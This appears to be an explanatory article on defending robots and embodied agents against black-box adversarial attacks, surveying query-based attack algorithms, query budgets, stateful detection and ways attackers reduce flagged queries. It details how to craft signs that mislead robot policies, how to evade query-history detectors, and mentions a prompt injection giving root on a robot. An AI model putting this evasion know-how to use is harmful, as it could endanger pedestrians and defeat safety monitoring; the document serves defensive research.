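# Defending robots and other embodied agents against attackers who probe them with repeated queries

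## Black-box attacks, query histories and robots: the background

In a black-box attack on an AI model, the attacker can observe the model's outputs but has no access to its parameters. The attacker sends repeated inputs and uses the outputs to search for an input that makes the model fail. Researchers have studied such attacks mostly on image classifiers and other models that companies offer over the internet, and some have proposed detecting attackers by keeping a history of past inputs. An embodied agent is an AI system that senses and acts in the physical world, such as a robot arm, a legged robot, a drone or a driverless car. It also takes inputs and responds visibly, so both the attack and the defence might apply to it.

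Suppose a delivery robot passes the same block of flats every afternoon, and someone there wants to stop it. The person tapes a few coloured shapes to a sign and holds it in view of the robot's cameras, but the robot rolls past. Over the following days, the person makes the shapes larger, then changes their colour, then moves them closer to the edge of the sign. On the ninth try, the robot stops. The same sign will probably work again the next day, and perhaps on other robots of the same make.

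Something close to this has happened in experiments. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) showed drones and driving agents signs with readable commands. In one example, pedestrians are crossing in front of a driving agent that runs on the language model GPT-4o. Signs reading "Go Onward" and "Proceed" did not change the agent's decision to stop, but a "Proceed" sign in slightly different colours changed the decision to driving on. Against a real robotic vehicle, the researchers' best attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal, as a given study defines it) was at least 87%. Their attacker never touches the vehicle or breaks into its software. Unlike the person outside the flats, this attacker tests signs beforehand, offline or through a remote interface to the model, and only then brings one to the street.

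### Adversarial examples

An altered sign like this is an adversarial example, an input that someone has changed, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. The idea is older than modern neural networks. A taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US standards institute NIST (2025) traces early cases to 2004 work on fooling spam filters. In 2013 two groups independently found a general method that also worked on neural networks. To a human eye, the altered images could look identical to the originals.

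Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, write the attacker's task as an optimisation problem, in essence this one:

$$\delta^{*}=\arg\max_{\delta}\ \ell\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \|\delta\|<\varepsilon$$

Here $x$ is the original input, such as a camera image of an ordinary sign, and $y$ is the correct answer. The function $f$ is the model, $\delta$ is the attacker's change to the input, and $\ell$ is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker tries to make the loss as high as possible while keeping the size of the change below a limit $\varepsilon$. The limit is meant to keep the correct answer the same, as a slightly speckled picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer, such as "stop", minimises the loss for that answer instead.

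An attacker using a printed sign cannot set individual pixels in the robot's camera image. The light and viewing angle change as the robot approaches, so one design has to work across many different images. The usual physical form is an adversarial patch, a printed or displayed pattern that misleads a model whenever it appears in the camera's view. Black and white stickers on road signs, which NIST gives as an early physical example, work similarly. Burbano and colleagues' signs fit the definition only loosely, because they are not subtle and anyone can read them.

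### What the attacker can see

An attacker with white-box access knows the model's architecture and parameters, and so can compute the gradient of the loss. The gradient gives the direction in which a small change to the input raises the loss fastest. The attacker can then change the input slightly in that direction and repeat. The whole process requires no contact with the target.

A black-box attacker cannot access the target model's gradients, so it has to work by trial and error. Each trial is a query, which consists of one input presented to the target and whatever the attacker can observe of the response. An attack's query budget is the number of queries it uses or is allowed. There is no sharp line between white-box and black-box access, and NIST has a "gray-box" category for cases in between. Burbano and colleagues call their attacker black-box even though it knows the robot's task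 and the standing instructions that the robot's model receives.

How much an attacker learns from a query depends on the feedback. Score feedback includes the model's confidence in its answer. If the confidence in "no stop sign" drops from 97% to 91%, the attacker has learned something useful even though the answer hasn't changed. Hard-label feedback is only the final decision, so most small changes appear to do nothing, and an attack can take far more queries. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018) attacked a standard image classifier, aiming each time for a specific wrong answer. They needed a median of 11,550 queries when they had scores for every class, and about 2.7 million when they had only labels.

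The feedback an attacker gets depends on whether they can read the robot's commands. Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, argued that attacks using only the final decision are the relevant ones for real systems such as autonomous cars, because outsiders rarely see scores. That fits the person outside the flats, who learns only whether the robot stopped. It fits less well when the attacker can read the commands, which come from a policy, a model that maps what the robot senses, and any instruction it has, to its next action. Many recent policies are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written or spoken instruction and output robot actions. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026), a study of attacks on VLAs, defines black-box access as receiving the action that the robot would carry out, in continuous numbers. This includes no confidence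 score, but it gives much more information than a label, because the attacker can measure how far the action is from the desired one and see whether the last change to the patch helped.

Someone watching a robot from the street can also learn less than they would from the model's label, because the robot's behaviour need not follow the model's latest output. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024) reports that many commercial systems in cars remember a detected sign until the car has passed its position. To hide a sign from such a system, an attacker has to fool the model whenever it might detect the sign. The same memory presumably helps an attacker who uses a fake sign, since one false detection would persist.

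Some attacks hardly query the target. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds an adversarial example on a surrogate model, a stand-in they have and can inspect, and then uses the example on the target. This works because models trained for the same task tend to share mistakes. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) listed among earlier findings that one altered input often fools several classifiers with different architectures or training data. Transfer is less reliable than a search on the target itself, and Ilyas and colleagues note that it often fails when the attacker wants a specific wrong answer. Some attackers combine the two approaches by querying the target to train the surrogate.

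### The traces that a search leaves

Defenders first tried to recognise adversarial examples one at a time, with poor results. NIST cites work that bypassed ten such detection methods, and a later finding that detecting these inputs is as hard as building a model that resists them. Stateful detection means detecting an attack from the history of queries rather than from a single input. The ninth sign outside the flats, taken alone, might be dirty or vandalised, but dirt or vandalism is a less likely explanation for nine versions of one sign in nine days, each slightly different from the last.

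Chen and colleagues, who introduced the approach, give two reasons why an attacker's queries should be close together. The attack moves in small steps, so each candidate resembles the one before. And when the model returns only labels, the attacker has to sample many points around the current candidate to find out which direction to move. Their detector stores recent queries and raises an alarm when a new one is too close to several old ones. They chose the threshold to give a false positive rate of 0.1% on ordinary images. The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs, or sequences of inputs, that a detector flags.

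The approach assumes that harmless users do not also send runs of near-identical inputs. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) cites security-camera stills as a case where they do, and a robot's camera produces a similar stream all day. In a transfer attack, if the attacker does all the searching on a surrogate model, the target's query history contains no trace of the search. Chen and colleagues say their method cannot detect this.

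### The parts of a deployed robot

An online classifier has one entrance, and the company that runs it sees everything that comes through. A robot has several.

*Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice* (Streeter, 2026) lists the sensors on one maker's delivery robots: cameras, LiDAR (which measures distance with laser light), GPS and an inertial unit that tracks the robot's own motion. Anyone nearby can put things in front of these sensors. Even plain black and white stripes could make a robot or vehicle misjudge how far away an obstacle is, according to the University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026).

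The policy takes in sensor data and sets targets, which a low-level controller turns into motor commands. In the humanoid robot described in Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, the policy sets new joint targets 200 times a second, and the controller, which handles balance and contact, runs 1,000 times a second. The control period, the time between two successive actions, is therefore 5 milliseconds for the policy and 1 millisecond for the controller. Any check inside the control loop has to finish within that period.

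Many newer robots also have a language planner, a slower model that takes in a request and the scene and splits the job into steps. The planner may not run on the robot. Hansen and Xu (2026), in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, describe a Google planner that developers reach over the internet. It accepts streams of video, audio and text and leaves the movements to a separate VLA. An attacker with a developer's account could presumably test signs on such a planner without having a robot. Google, rather than the robot's owner, would then hold the record of those queries.

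A safety stop can override the rest of the system. Serve's robots combine learned perception with a rule-based guardrail, and trained supervisors can step in remotely. This layer is a poor defence in the opening case because it halts the robot when in doubt, which is what the attacker wants. It may still leave useful evidence, since Streeter writes that the system flags when a robot cannot proceed safely and a remote supervisor then gives guidance. A supervisor might therefore see the successful ninth sign, but the eight failed attempts would go unnoticed.

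The last part is the link to the maker's servers. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) documents one on the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid. The robot sends a report on its state every 300 seconds and receives software updates over the same kind of connection. A maker can use such links to compare events across a fleet, meaning all the robots of one operator or maker that run the same or similar models. However, the comparison comes late, since a policy running at Figure's 200 actions a second would take 60,000 actions between two such reports.

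| Part | What an outsider can feed it | What a detector there could work with |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Signs, patterns, sounds, false GPS signals | Raw images and readings |
| Policy | Whatever the sensors pass on, plus any instruction | Images paired with the actions that followed |
| Language planner | Speech, typed requests, text within camera images | Requests and planned steps, possibly from many customers |
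| Low-level controller | Nothing directly, short of a break-in | Unusual movements |
| Safety stop | Objects or people in the robot's way | Each stop and what triggered it |
| Maker's servers | Nothing directly, short of a break-in | Records from the whole fleet, after a delay |

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, describes how one misclassified object leads to a flawed plan and then to a dangerous movement. Its table of attacks on visual perception suggests that there is little evidence about black-box physical attacks, the case that matters here. Of the 29 attacks listed, 20 assume white-box access and only six are both black-box and physical.

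### What the defender wants

The ideal defence would be a robust model, one that gives the right answer for every input within the attacker's limit. Nobody knows how to build one without losing accuracy or adding heavy computation. NIST names three approaches that have held up reasonably well. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data, takes a lot of computation and usually makes the model less accurate on ordinary inputs. Randomized smoothing, which averages the model's answers over noisy copies of the input, also reduces accuracy, and formal verification requires heavy computation. Many other defences looked good until someone tried an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. NIST cites one study in which such attacks broke 13 of them.

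Stateful detection has a more modest goal. It leaves the model as easy to fool as before, but Chen and colleagues want it to make adversarial examples harder to produce and to notice an attempt before it succeeds. They measure success by how many times the detector catches the attacker during an attack, because each time the attacker loses an account and has to open another, perhaps with a new phone number or credit card. At the rates that Ilyas and colleagues quote for one commercial service, a million queries cost about $2,400, so the price of the queries themselves is not much of a barrier.

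A passer-by who attacks a robot on the street has no account to lose, but each query takes time and happens in front of a camera. If showing each sign took half a minute, the 11,550 queries from the score-feedback experiment would take four days without a break. A defender who can force a search that long, and who has someone looking at the record, has a fair chance of stepping in before it ends.

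That reasoning depends on the attacker carrying out a long search, and real attackers may not bother. NIST describes a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages in which the researchers picked out 100 adversarial examples from 4,600 pages that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images, without using optimisation. Similarly, someone who tries a dozen crude signs might, with some luck, stop a delivery robot without producing the long run of near-identical queries that a query detector is built to find.

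## How many queries an attack needs

Attackers who search systematically have needed anywhere from about ten queries to several million to fool an image classifier. The number depends mainly on the search method, the feedback the attacker gets, the size of the allowed change to the image, and the goal. A targeted attack, which needs one particular wrong answer, usually takes more queries than an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong answer. Nearly all the measurements come from image classifiers rather than robot policies.

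Most studies limit the attacker's change to an image in one of two ways. An $\ell_\infty$ limit caps the change to any single colour value. If colour values run from 0 to 1, a limit of 8/255 lets each one change by at most about 0.03. An $\ell_2$ limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole change, so a few pixels can change a lot if the rest hardly change.

### Estimating a gradient from nearby samples

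An attacker who sees scores can measure the slope that a white-box attacker would compute. Ilyas and colleagues do this with natural evolution strategies (NES), a general method for optimising a function without its gradient. The attacker picks a random direction, moves the image slightly along it and then slightly the opposite way, and compares the two scores. Averaging over $n$ directions gives the estimate:

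$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[P(x+\sigma u_i)-P(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i$$

Here $P$ is the model's score for the label the attacker wants, $u_i$ is a random direction and $\sigma$ is the size of the test step. Each direction requires two queries.

Take an image with only two grey pixels, both at 0.5, to which the model gives a 10% chance of being a stop sign. Suppose that raising the first pixel by 0.1 adds 3 percentage points to this score, and raising the second by 0.1 takes away 1 point. The true gradient is then $(0.3,\,-0.1)$, but the attacker doesn't know that. With $\sigma=0.1$ and two conveniently round directions, the four queries give:

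| Direction $u$ | Score at $x+\sigma u$ | Score at $x-\sigma u$ | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 12% | 8% | 0.04 |
| (1, −1) | 14% | 6% | 0.08 |

$$\hat g=\frac{0.04\,(1,1)+0.08\,(1,-1)}{2\times 2\times 0.1}=\frac{(0.12,\,-0.04)}{0.4}=(0.3,\,-0.1)$$

The estimate is exact because the two directions happen to be at right angles. If the second direction had been (1, 0.5), the scores would have been 12.5% and 7.5%, and the estimate about (0.23, 0.16). The sign for the second pixel is wrong, so the attacker would have brightened that pixel when it needed darkening.

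The attacker then moves every pixel up or down by the same small amount, according to the sign of the estimate, trims the result back to the permitted limit and repeats the process. In the example, a step of 0.05 brings the pixels to 0.55 and 0.45 and the score to 12%. With a budget of $L$ queries and $N$ queries per estimate, the attacker can take $L/N$ steps.

A real image has far more than two pixels. Inception-v3, the classifier that Ilyas and colleagues attacked, takes colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, or 268,203 separate numbers. Testing each number on its own, once up and once down, would take more than half a million queries for a single gradient. Random directions do not get round this. In a space with $d$ dimensions, a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient, so most of what it adds to the estimate is noise. If the score follows a straight slope near the image,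 the expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat g-g\|^2=\frac{d+1}{n}\,\|g\|^2$$

Keeping the error constant therefore takes a number of samples proportional to $d$. For Inception-v3, even reducing the error to the size of the gradient itself would take about 268,000 pairs.

The attack succeeds with far fewer queries because it doesn't need an accurate gradient. Over many steps, the noise in its gradient estimates partly cancels and the small useful component adds up, which is how a median of 11,550 queries could be enough for an entire targeted attack. The attack relies on the score changing smoothly, however. *NATTACK* (2019) reports that the attack's performance varies from network to network, probably because the estimates are unstable on networks that aren't smooth.

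If the model in the two-pixel example had returned only its top label, all four queries would presumably have produced the same answer, since "stop sign" never got above 14%. To attack a model that returns only labels, Ilyas and colleagues start from a picture that already gets the label they want. They add random noise to it many times and use the share of noisy copies that keep the label as a substitute for the score. Each estimate takes a batch of queries. When the model returned the top label and its score, but no other scores, their attack needed a median of 49,624 queries.

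### Following the decision boundary

Other label-only attacks work directly with the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where the model's answer changes. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues begins with an image that the model already gets wrong and gradually makes it look more like the original. For an untargeted attack the starting image can be random noise, and for a targeted one it is any picture of the wanted class. The attack then repeats three steps:

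1. Make a small random move sideways, which keeps the image at the same distance from the original, and query the model.
2. If the model is still wrong, move slightly towards the original and query again.
3. Keep the new image if the model is still wrong, and otherwise go back to the old one.

The attack adjusts its own step size. Over short distances the boundary is nearly flat, so about half of all sideways moves should stay on the adversarial side. If far fewer do, the steps are too long and the attack shortens them.

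These moves are blind, and the attack throws many of them away. HopSkipJump, a later attack, uses the same yes-or-no answers to work out which way the boundary faces. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, describe its steps. It first finds a point on the boundary by binary search between the original and the current adversarial image, which takes about ten queries for a precision of one part in a thousand. It then queries $n$ random points around that one and averages their directions:

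$$\hat v=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i\,r_i$$

The number $z_i$ is $+1$ if the model gets the point in direction $r_i$ wrong and $-1$ if it gets it right. The formula resembles the NES estimate, except that each sample contributes only a sign. A sample that barely crosses the boundary therefore counts as much as one that lands far beyond it, which makes the estimate noisier. Finally, the attack takes a long step along $\hat v$ and keeps halving it until the image fools the model. In the paper's ImageNet runs with an $\ell_2$ limit, the random sampling used 93% of all queries.

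### Random search

The Square Attack uses scores but doesn't estimate a gradient. It places coloured squares of various sizes on the image and keeps those that move the score in the direction the attacker wants. A single square can change thousands of pixels at once, so the number of trials doesn't have to grow with the number of pixels. In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) attribute much of the attack's efficiency to its starting pattern, which suits convolutional networks, the older type of image model. Their attack, RIBA, trains a tiny network on the answers so far to predict which changes will raise the score. For every query, it updates this network 40 times and the part that proposes changes 120 times, so it uses more of the attacker's computing to reduce the number of queries.

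RayS applies a similar idea when the attacker sees only labels. It considers only changes that move each pixel value up or down by the same amount (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*). It starts with every value going up, tries reversing half of the image, then quarters, then eighths, and keeps each reversal that brings the boundary closer. Reversing a large block at once often works because neighbouring pixels tend to affect a classifier in similar ways.

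### What the theory can guarantee

Theoretical results give either an upper or a lower bound on the number of queries an attack needs. An upper bound shows that a particular method can succeed with that many queries, and a lower bound shows that no attacker can succeed with fewer.

Debenedetti and colleagues adapt two upper bounds from earlier work. Both concern $g(\theta)$, the distance from the original image to the boundary in direction $\theta$, which the attacker tries to reduce. For estimates built from signs, as in HopSkipJump, the bound assumes that $g$ changes no faster than some fixed rate and that its gradient stays below a constant. After $T$ rounds, the gradient of $g$ has an expected size of order $\sqrt{d/T}$, and the search has used on the order of $T^2d$ queries. Getting the gradient below a fixed level therefore requires $T$ to grow in proportion to $d$, so the bound on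 queries grows as $d^3$, which is a factor of 64 when an image's width and height double.

An older attack called OPT measures the distance to the boundary in each sampled direction, using several queries each time. Its theorem also assumes a gradient that is bounded and changes gradually. By the same reasoning, the number of distance measurements grows only in proportion to $d$. A measured distance is much more useful to the attacker than a sign, just as a score is much more useful than a label. Both results leave the constants unknown and cover only the descent to a flat spot, where no small change of direction brings the boundary closer. The boundary may still be further away there than the attacker's limit allows.

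Liu and colleagues analyse a cruder method, which draws random up-or-down patterns until one lines up with the true gradient. Their theorem covers any fixed gradient direction and assumes that the patterns are independent and uniformly random. The number of samples in their guarantee grows exponentially with $d$. For a small image from the CIFAR-10 dataset, where $d$ is 3,072, the theorem guarantees an even chance of reaching an alignment of 0.1 (where 1 is perfect) after about 15 trillion samples. This is an upper bound, and a normal approximation suggests about 50 million would be enough, but both numbers are too large for a practical attack. Structured searches such as RayS avoid the problem by moving pixels in blocks, and they don't need the whole gradient. Liu and colleagues cite findings that getting the signs right for the 20 to 30% of pixels that matter most is enough to fool a classifier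 on over 70% of images, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

A defender would prefer lower bounds on the number of queries. *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks* (Głuch and Urbanke, 2020) defines query complexity as the smallest number of queries with which some attacker can do at least half as much damage as one who knows the model completely, for 99% of the training sets that could have produced the model. In this setting, there are two classes that never overlap, the attacker's changes to inputs are limited in $\ell_2$ norm, and each query returns only a label. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the task and the training algorithm, but not the training set. After the last query, the attacker must commit to a rule that assigns a small change to every input.

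Their main theorem comes down to counting. After $q$ yes-or-no answers there are at most $2^q$ possible records, and so at most $2^q$ rules that the attacker might end up with. Suppose that any one rule works against at most a share $p$ of the models that training could have produced. The attacker can then beat at most a share $2^q p$ of them, so succeeding with probability $1-\kappa$ requires

$$q\;\geq\;\log_2\frac{1-\kappa}{p}$$

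If each rule works against only one in a million possible models, the attacker needs about 20 queries. The bound is high only when training could produce a huge variety of decision boundaries.

Nearest-neighbour classifiers have this property because they copy the label of the closest training example, so their boundary depends on where individual examples happen to fall. Głuch and Urbanke consider data on two parallel line segments in a plane, far enough apart. They prove that an attacker who must come within a certain fraction of the best possible result needs a number of queries that grows in proportion to the size of the training set. By contrast, if the classifier for the same data is a straight line, an attacker can locate it with two binary searches.

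Neural networks are harder to analyse. The closest case in the paper is a one-layer network with squared activations that has to tell two concentric spheres apart. Głuch and Urbanke prove a lower bound on the number of queries, proportional to $d$, for a simplified version of the network's errors. Extending the bound to the network itself depends on a conjecture. They expect about $d^2$ queries to be enough for an attack.

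Another theorem in the paper applies to any training algorithm whose mistakes are spread out, meaning that each point near the data is misclassified with probability at most $C\delta$, where $\delta$ is the overall error rate. If an attacker with full knowledge could fool the model on a share $\eta$ of inputs, the lower bound on queries is $\log_2(\eta/3C\delta)$. With $C=1$, a 1% error rate and half of all inputs vulnerable, the bound is about four queries. For a classifier that makes one mistake in $10^{20}$, it would be about 64. The paper also has a defence that works on any classifier by adding randomness, but its guarantee shrinks as $1/\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the input dimension. For an ordinary ImageNet picture, ignoring constants, a guarantee against 100 queries would hold only for changes smaller than about 1/39,000 of the gap between the classes. None of these results rules out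 an attack that needs few queries on the kind of network a robot uses, so a defender has to rely on measured query budgets.

### From millions of queries to a few dozen

The first label-only attacks needed many queries. Debenedetti and colleagues say the original Boundary Attack needs over 100,000 to find small changes reliably. In their own ImageNet tests, however, it reached an $\ell_2$ distance of 10 after a median of 4,555 queries. They used some improved settings and stopped at a fixed distance, whereas Brendel and colleagues looked for the smallest change they could find. HopSkipJump reached the same distance in 1,752 queries.

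More recent reductions come from a better starting point. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, a public model that matches images with text, as the surrogate. From text descriptions of the wanted class and the other classes, it computes a single pattern that moves CLIP's output for almost any image towards the wanted class. The pattern often works on other models without any queries. It can also serve as the starting point for the Sign Flip Attack, a label-only method that randomly reverses the signs of a few entries in the change made to the image. Against a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet, with an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 16/255, this starting point cut the average from 10,522 queries to 2,350. Half of the images needed no more than 12 queries, so the other half must have averaged about 4,700.

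Liu and colleagues choose their starting direction from the mix of coarse and fine detail in the image, without a surrogate. This step requires no queries, and they designed it for attacks limited to fewer than 100 queries.

| Measured by | Attack | Data and model | Limit | Feedback and goal | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | NES | ImageNet, Inception-v3 | $\ell_\infty$ 0.05 | All scores, targeted | Median 11,550 |
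| Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | NES, label-only version | ImageNet, Inception-v3 | $\ell_\infty$ 0.05 | Label, targeted | Median 2.7 million |
| Debenedetti and colleagues, 2023 | Boundary Attack | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | $\ell_2$ 10 | Label, untargeted | Median 4,555 |
| Debenedetti and colleagues, 2023 | HopSkipJump | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | $\ell_2$ 10 | Label, untargeted | Median 1,752 |
| Debenedetti and colleagues, 2023 | HopSkipJump | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | Label, untargeted | Median 3,591 |
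| Debenedetti and colleagues, 2023 | RayS | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | Label, untargeted | Median 328 |
| Xu and colleagues, 2025 | Sign Flip | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | $\ell_\infty$ 16/255 | Label, targeted | Mean 10,522 |
| Xu and colleagues, 2025 | Sign Flip with surrogate start | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | $\ell_\infty$ 16/255 | Label, targeted | Mean 2,350 |
| Krone and colleagues, 2026 | Square Attack | ImageNet, Inception-v3 | $\ell_\infty$ 0.05 | All scores, untargeted | Median 31, mean 221 |
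| Krone and colleagues, 2026 | Square Attack | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | $\ell_\infty$ 0.05 | All scores, untargeted | Median 102, mean 204 |
| Krone and colleagues, 2026 | RIBA | ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | $\ell_\infty$ 0.05 | All scores, untargeted | Median 79, mean 311 |
| Krone and colleagues, 2026 | RIBA | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | All scores, untargeted | Median 50, mean 107 |

The drop from 11,550 to 31 queries on Inception-v3 overstates the progress. The model, limit and feedback were the same, but Ilyas and colleagues needed a specific wrong label, while Krone and colleagues accepted any wrong label. In a cleaner comparison by Debenedetti and colleagues, RayS needed less than a tenth of HopSkipJump's queries for the same label-only task.

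The number of queries also depends on the type of model. The Square Attack's median query count more than triples on ViT-B/16, a transformer for which its starting pattern is less suitable. Adversarial training makes a bigger difference. Krone and colleagues ran RIBA on 100 CIFAR-10 images against one of the most robust public models, again with scores and a limit of 8/255. It fooled the model on only 18 of them, with a median of 414 queries. A strong white-box attack also succeeded on 18%, so the model's robustness probably limited RIBA, rather than a shortage of queries.

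### Why the average misleads

Most studies average the number of queries only over the attacks that succeeded. This makes a weak attack look more efficient than it is, because it succeeds on the easy images and the average leaves out the hard ones. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) tested several score-based attacks on ImageNet with a cap of 100 queries per image. Against ResNet-50, AdvFlow averaged 18.28 queries and DIFAttack averaged 36.99, but AdvFlow fooled the model on only 18.56% of the images, compared with 46.67% for DIFAttack.

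Suppose that every failed run used all 100 queries. The average cost per successful image is then

$$\text{AdvFlow: }\frac{0.1856\times18.28+0.8144\times100}{0.1856}\approx 457\qquad \text{DIFAttack: }\frac{0.4667\times36.99+0.5333\times100}{0.4667}\approx 151$$

The order reverses, and AdvFlow turns out to be three times as expensive.

Even when nearly every attack succeeds, a few difficult images can account for most of the mean number of queries. In Krone and colleagues' test on Inception-v3, the Square Attack took a mean of 2,779 queries on its hardest 5% of images, which accounted for roughly 60% of all queries in its successful runs. RIBA's mean there was lower, at 2,069, although its median over all images was twice the Square Attack's. In a smaller test, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (*How stealthy is stealthy?*, 2025) tried to make a classifier label cat photos as dogs, using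 scores and an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.1. The Square Attack needed fewer queries than the main alternatives but failed on 13 of 150 photos.

Which query count matters depends on how much choice the attacker has. An attacker who has to disguise one particular object may need far more queries than the median. One who can choose among many objects, or many places to put a sign, can give up on the difficult ones early and use closer to the median number of queries, or fewer. For a defender who wants to catch attackers before they succeed, a low median is more worrying than a low mean, because half of the attacks are over within the median number of queries.

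### When some queries cost more than others

A plain count treats all queries alike. Debenedetti and colleagues argue that this is wrong for systems that look for bad content, such as a filter for nude images on a social network. An upload that passes costs the attacker almost nothing, but one that the filter catches can cost the account. They call a query flagged if the model puts it in a class that the attacker is trying to avoid, and they write the total cost as

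$$\text{cost}=Q_{\text{total}}\,c_0+Q_{\text{flagged}}\,c_{\text{flagged}}$$

where $c_0$ is the small cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ the much larger extra cost of a flagged one. In their ImageNet runs, treating the original class as the flagged one, at least half of every attack's queries were flagged. For HopSkipJump it was 953 of 1,752, and for the Boundary Attack 3,843 of 4,555. This follows from the methods. Random samples around a boundary point fall on either side about equally often, and so do the steps of a binary search.

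An attacker can get fewer queries flagged by making more queries overall. A binary search finds the boundary to one part in a thousand in about ten queries, around five of them flagged. Reaching the same precision by starting on the safe side and moving forward one small step at a time takes up to a thousand queries, but only the last is flagged. A coarse pass followed by a fine one takes about 63 queries at most, two of them flagged.

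Debenedetti and colleagues built such searches into the existing attacks. Their version of RayS reached an $\ell_\infty$ limit of 8/255 with 103 to 181 flagged queries, less than half as many as the original, but made two to three times as many queries overall. The trade-off was much worse with HopSkipJump, where flagged queries fell by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 while unflagged queries rose by a factor of 350 to 1,400. On a commercial nudity detector, the original RayS needed 172 flagged queries to reach a median change of 32/255, and the stealthier version needed 79. The changes had to be larger there, partly because a real service accepts only ordinary image files, whose 256 levels per colour rule out very fine adjustments.

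Even harmless queries can add up when a platform limits how many each account can make. *Rewriting the Budget* (Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2025) uses the example of X, the social network, which allows 2,400 posts a day and suspends an account after perhaps ten violations. In an ordinary attack, with half of the queries flagged, the attacker would lose the account after about 20 posts. The stealthy HopSkipJump makes about a million harmless queries for every 100 flagged ones. If the attacker opens a new account each time one is suspended or reaches its daily limit, the flagged queries use up 10 accounts and the harmless ones about 400.

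Their alternative adjusts the search to the ratio $c$ between the cost of a flagged query and that of a harmless one. Each query tests a point $1/(c+1)$ of the way into the remaining interval, starting from the safe end. At $c=1$ this is ordinary binary search, and as $c$ grows it approaches the step-by-step version. At $c=1{,}000$, binary search costs about 2.5 times as much as this method. They also move the random sampling slightly into the safe region, so that fewer samples cross the boundary, and give the rare flagged answers more weight. Together, these changes lower the total cost by up to 40% in some settings.

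An attacker trying to stop the delivery robot faces the opposite risk, because the signs that work are the ones likely to be noticed. A boundary-following search has to begin with a sign that works. In the ImageNet runs, about 800 of HopSkipJump's 1,752 queries fooled the model, which would mean about 800 unexplained stops on the pavement. But Salmani and colleagues' method also works when the successful queries are the risky ones, so a careful attacker could do most of the searching with signs that the robot ignores.

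## What counts as a query when the target is a robot

For an online image classifier, a query is one call to the model. With a robot, a query can last from a fraction of a second to several minutes, depending on how the attacker reaches the robot. What the attacker learns and who could keep a record of the query also vary widely.

### Four kinds of access

The closest equivalent to an online classifier is a hosted policy, one that runs on a server. *Hidden in Plain Sight* assumes this kind of access. The attacker can submit any image, including an ordinary photograph with a patch pasted in by software, and gets back the predicted actions without any robot moving. The company that runs the server receives every query and can tie it to an account, so a history-based defence needs the fewest changes in this setting.

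Other attackers talk or type to the robot. They choose the words but not the scene, and the robot responds with a spoken reply, a refusal or a movement. A refusal that includes a reason may reveal more than a robot that stands still. If the words go to a planner on the internet, the planner's operator can log them, but a robot that processes speech on board may not keep them. Attackers can also use this channel to reach other parts of the robot. At the 2025 congress of the German hacker association CCC, Qu, Xu and Xiao described a prompt injection attack on the AI agent built into Unitree's robots. Prompt injection means giving a language model text that it wrongly treats as orders. The attack gave them root access, which is complete control of a computer.

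Someone who puts objects in the robot's view controls a small part of what the cameras record. They don't control the light, the robot's route or anything else in the street, and they see only how the robot behaves. The robot has the images, at least briefly, but no account name to attach to them.

In the last kind of access, the attacker owns a copy of the target. This could be a model with openly published weights, a robot of the same make, a simulator, or a model taken from a compromised device. The attacker can run any test on the copy for as long as they like.

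| Access | What the attacker controls | What comes back | Who could log it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted policy | Every pixel, and the instruction | Predicted actions, as numbers | The host, by account |
| Instruction channel | Words | A reply, a refusal or a movement | The planner's operator, or the robot if it stores speech |
| Objects in view | Part of the scene | Visible behaviour | The robot or its maker, if they keep the images |
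| Own copy | Everything | Everything up to the gradients, if the weights are readable | Normally only the attacker |

An attacker can have different access when searching for an attack than when carrying it out. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, the attacker searches by querying the policy but can only place a patch during the attack. The policy's host might then have a record of 200,000 queries, while the robot's owner sees one odd picture on a table.

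### One trial, hundreds of model calls

A physical trial counts as one query for the attacker. In each trial, the attacker presents one arrangement of objects to a working robot and observes how it behaves. If a delivery robot takes 30 seconds to roll past a sign the attacker is holding, and its policy runs ten times a second, the policy processes 300 images, each from a slightly different distance and angle. The attacker sees only whether the robot stops, slows down or swerves, and can't tell which of the 300 images made the difference.

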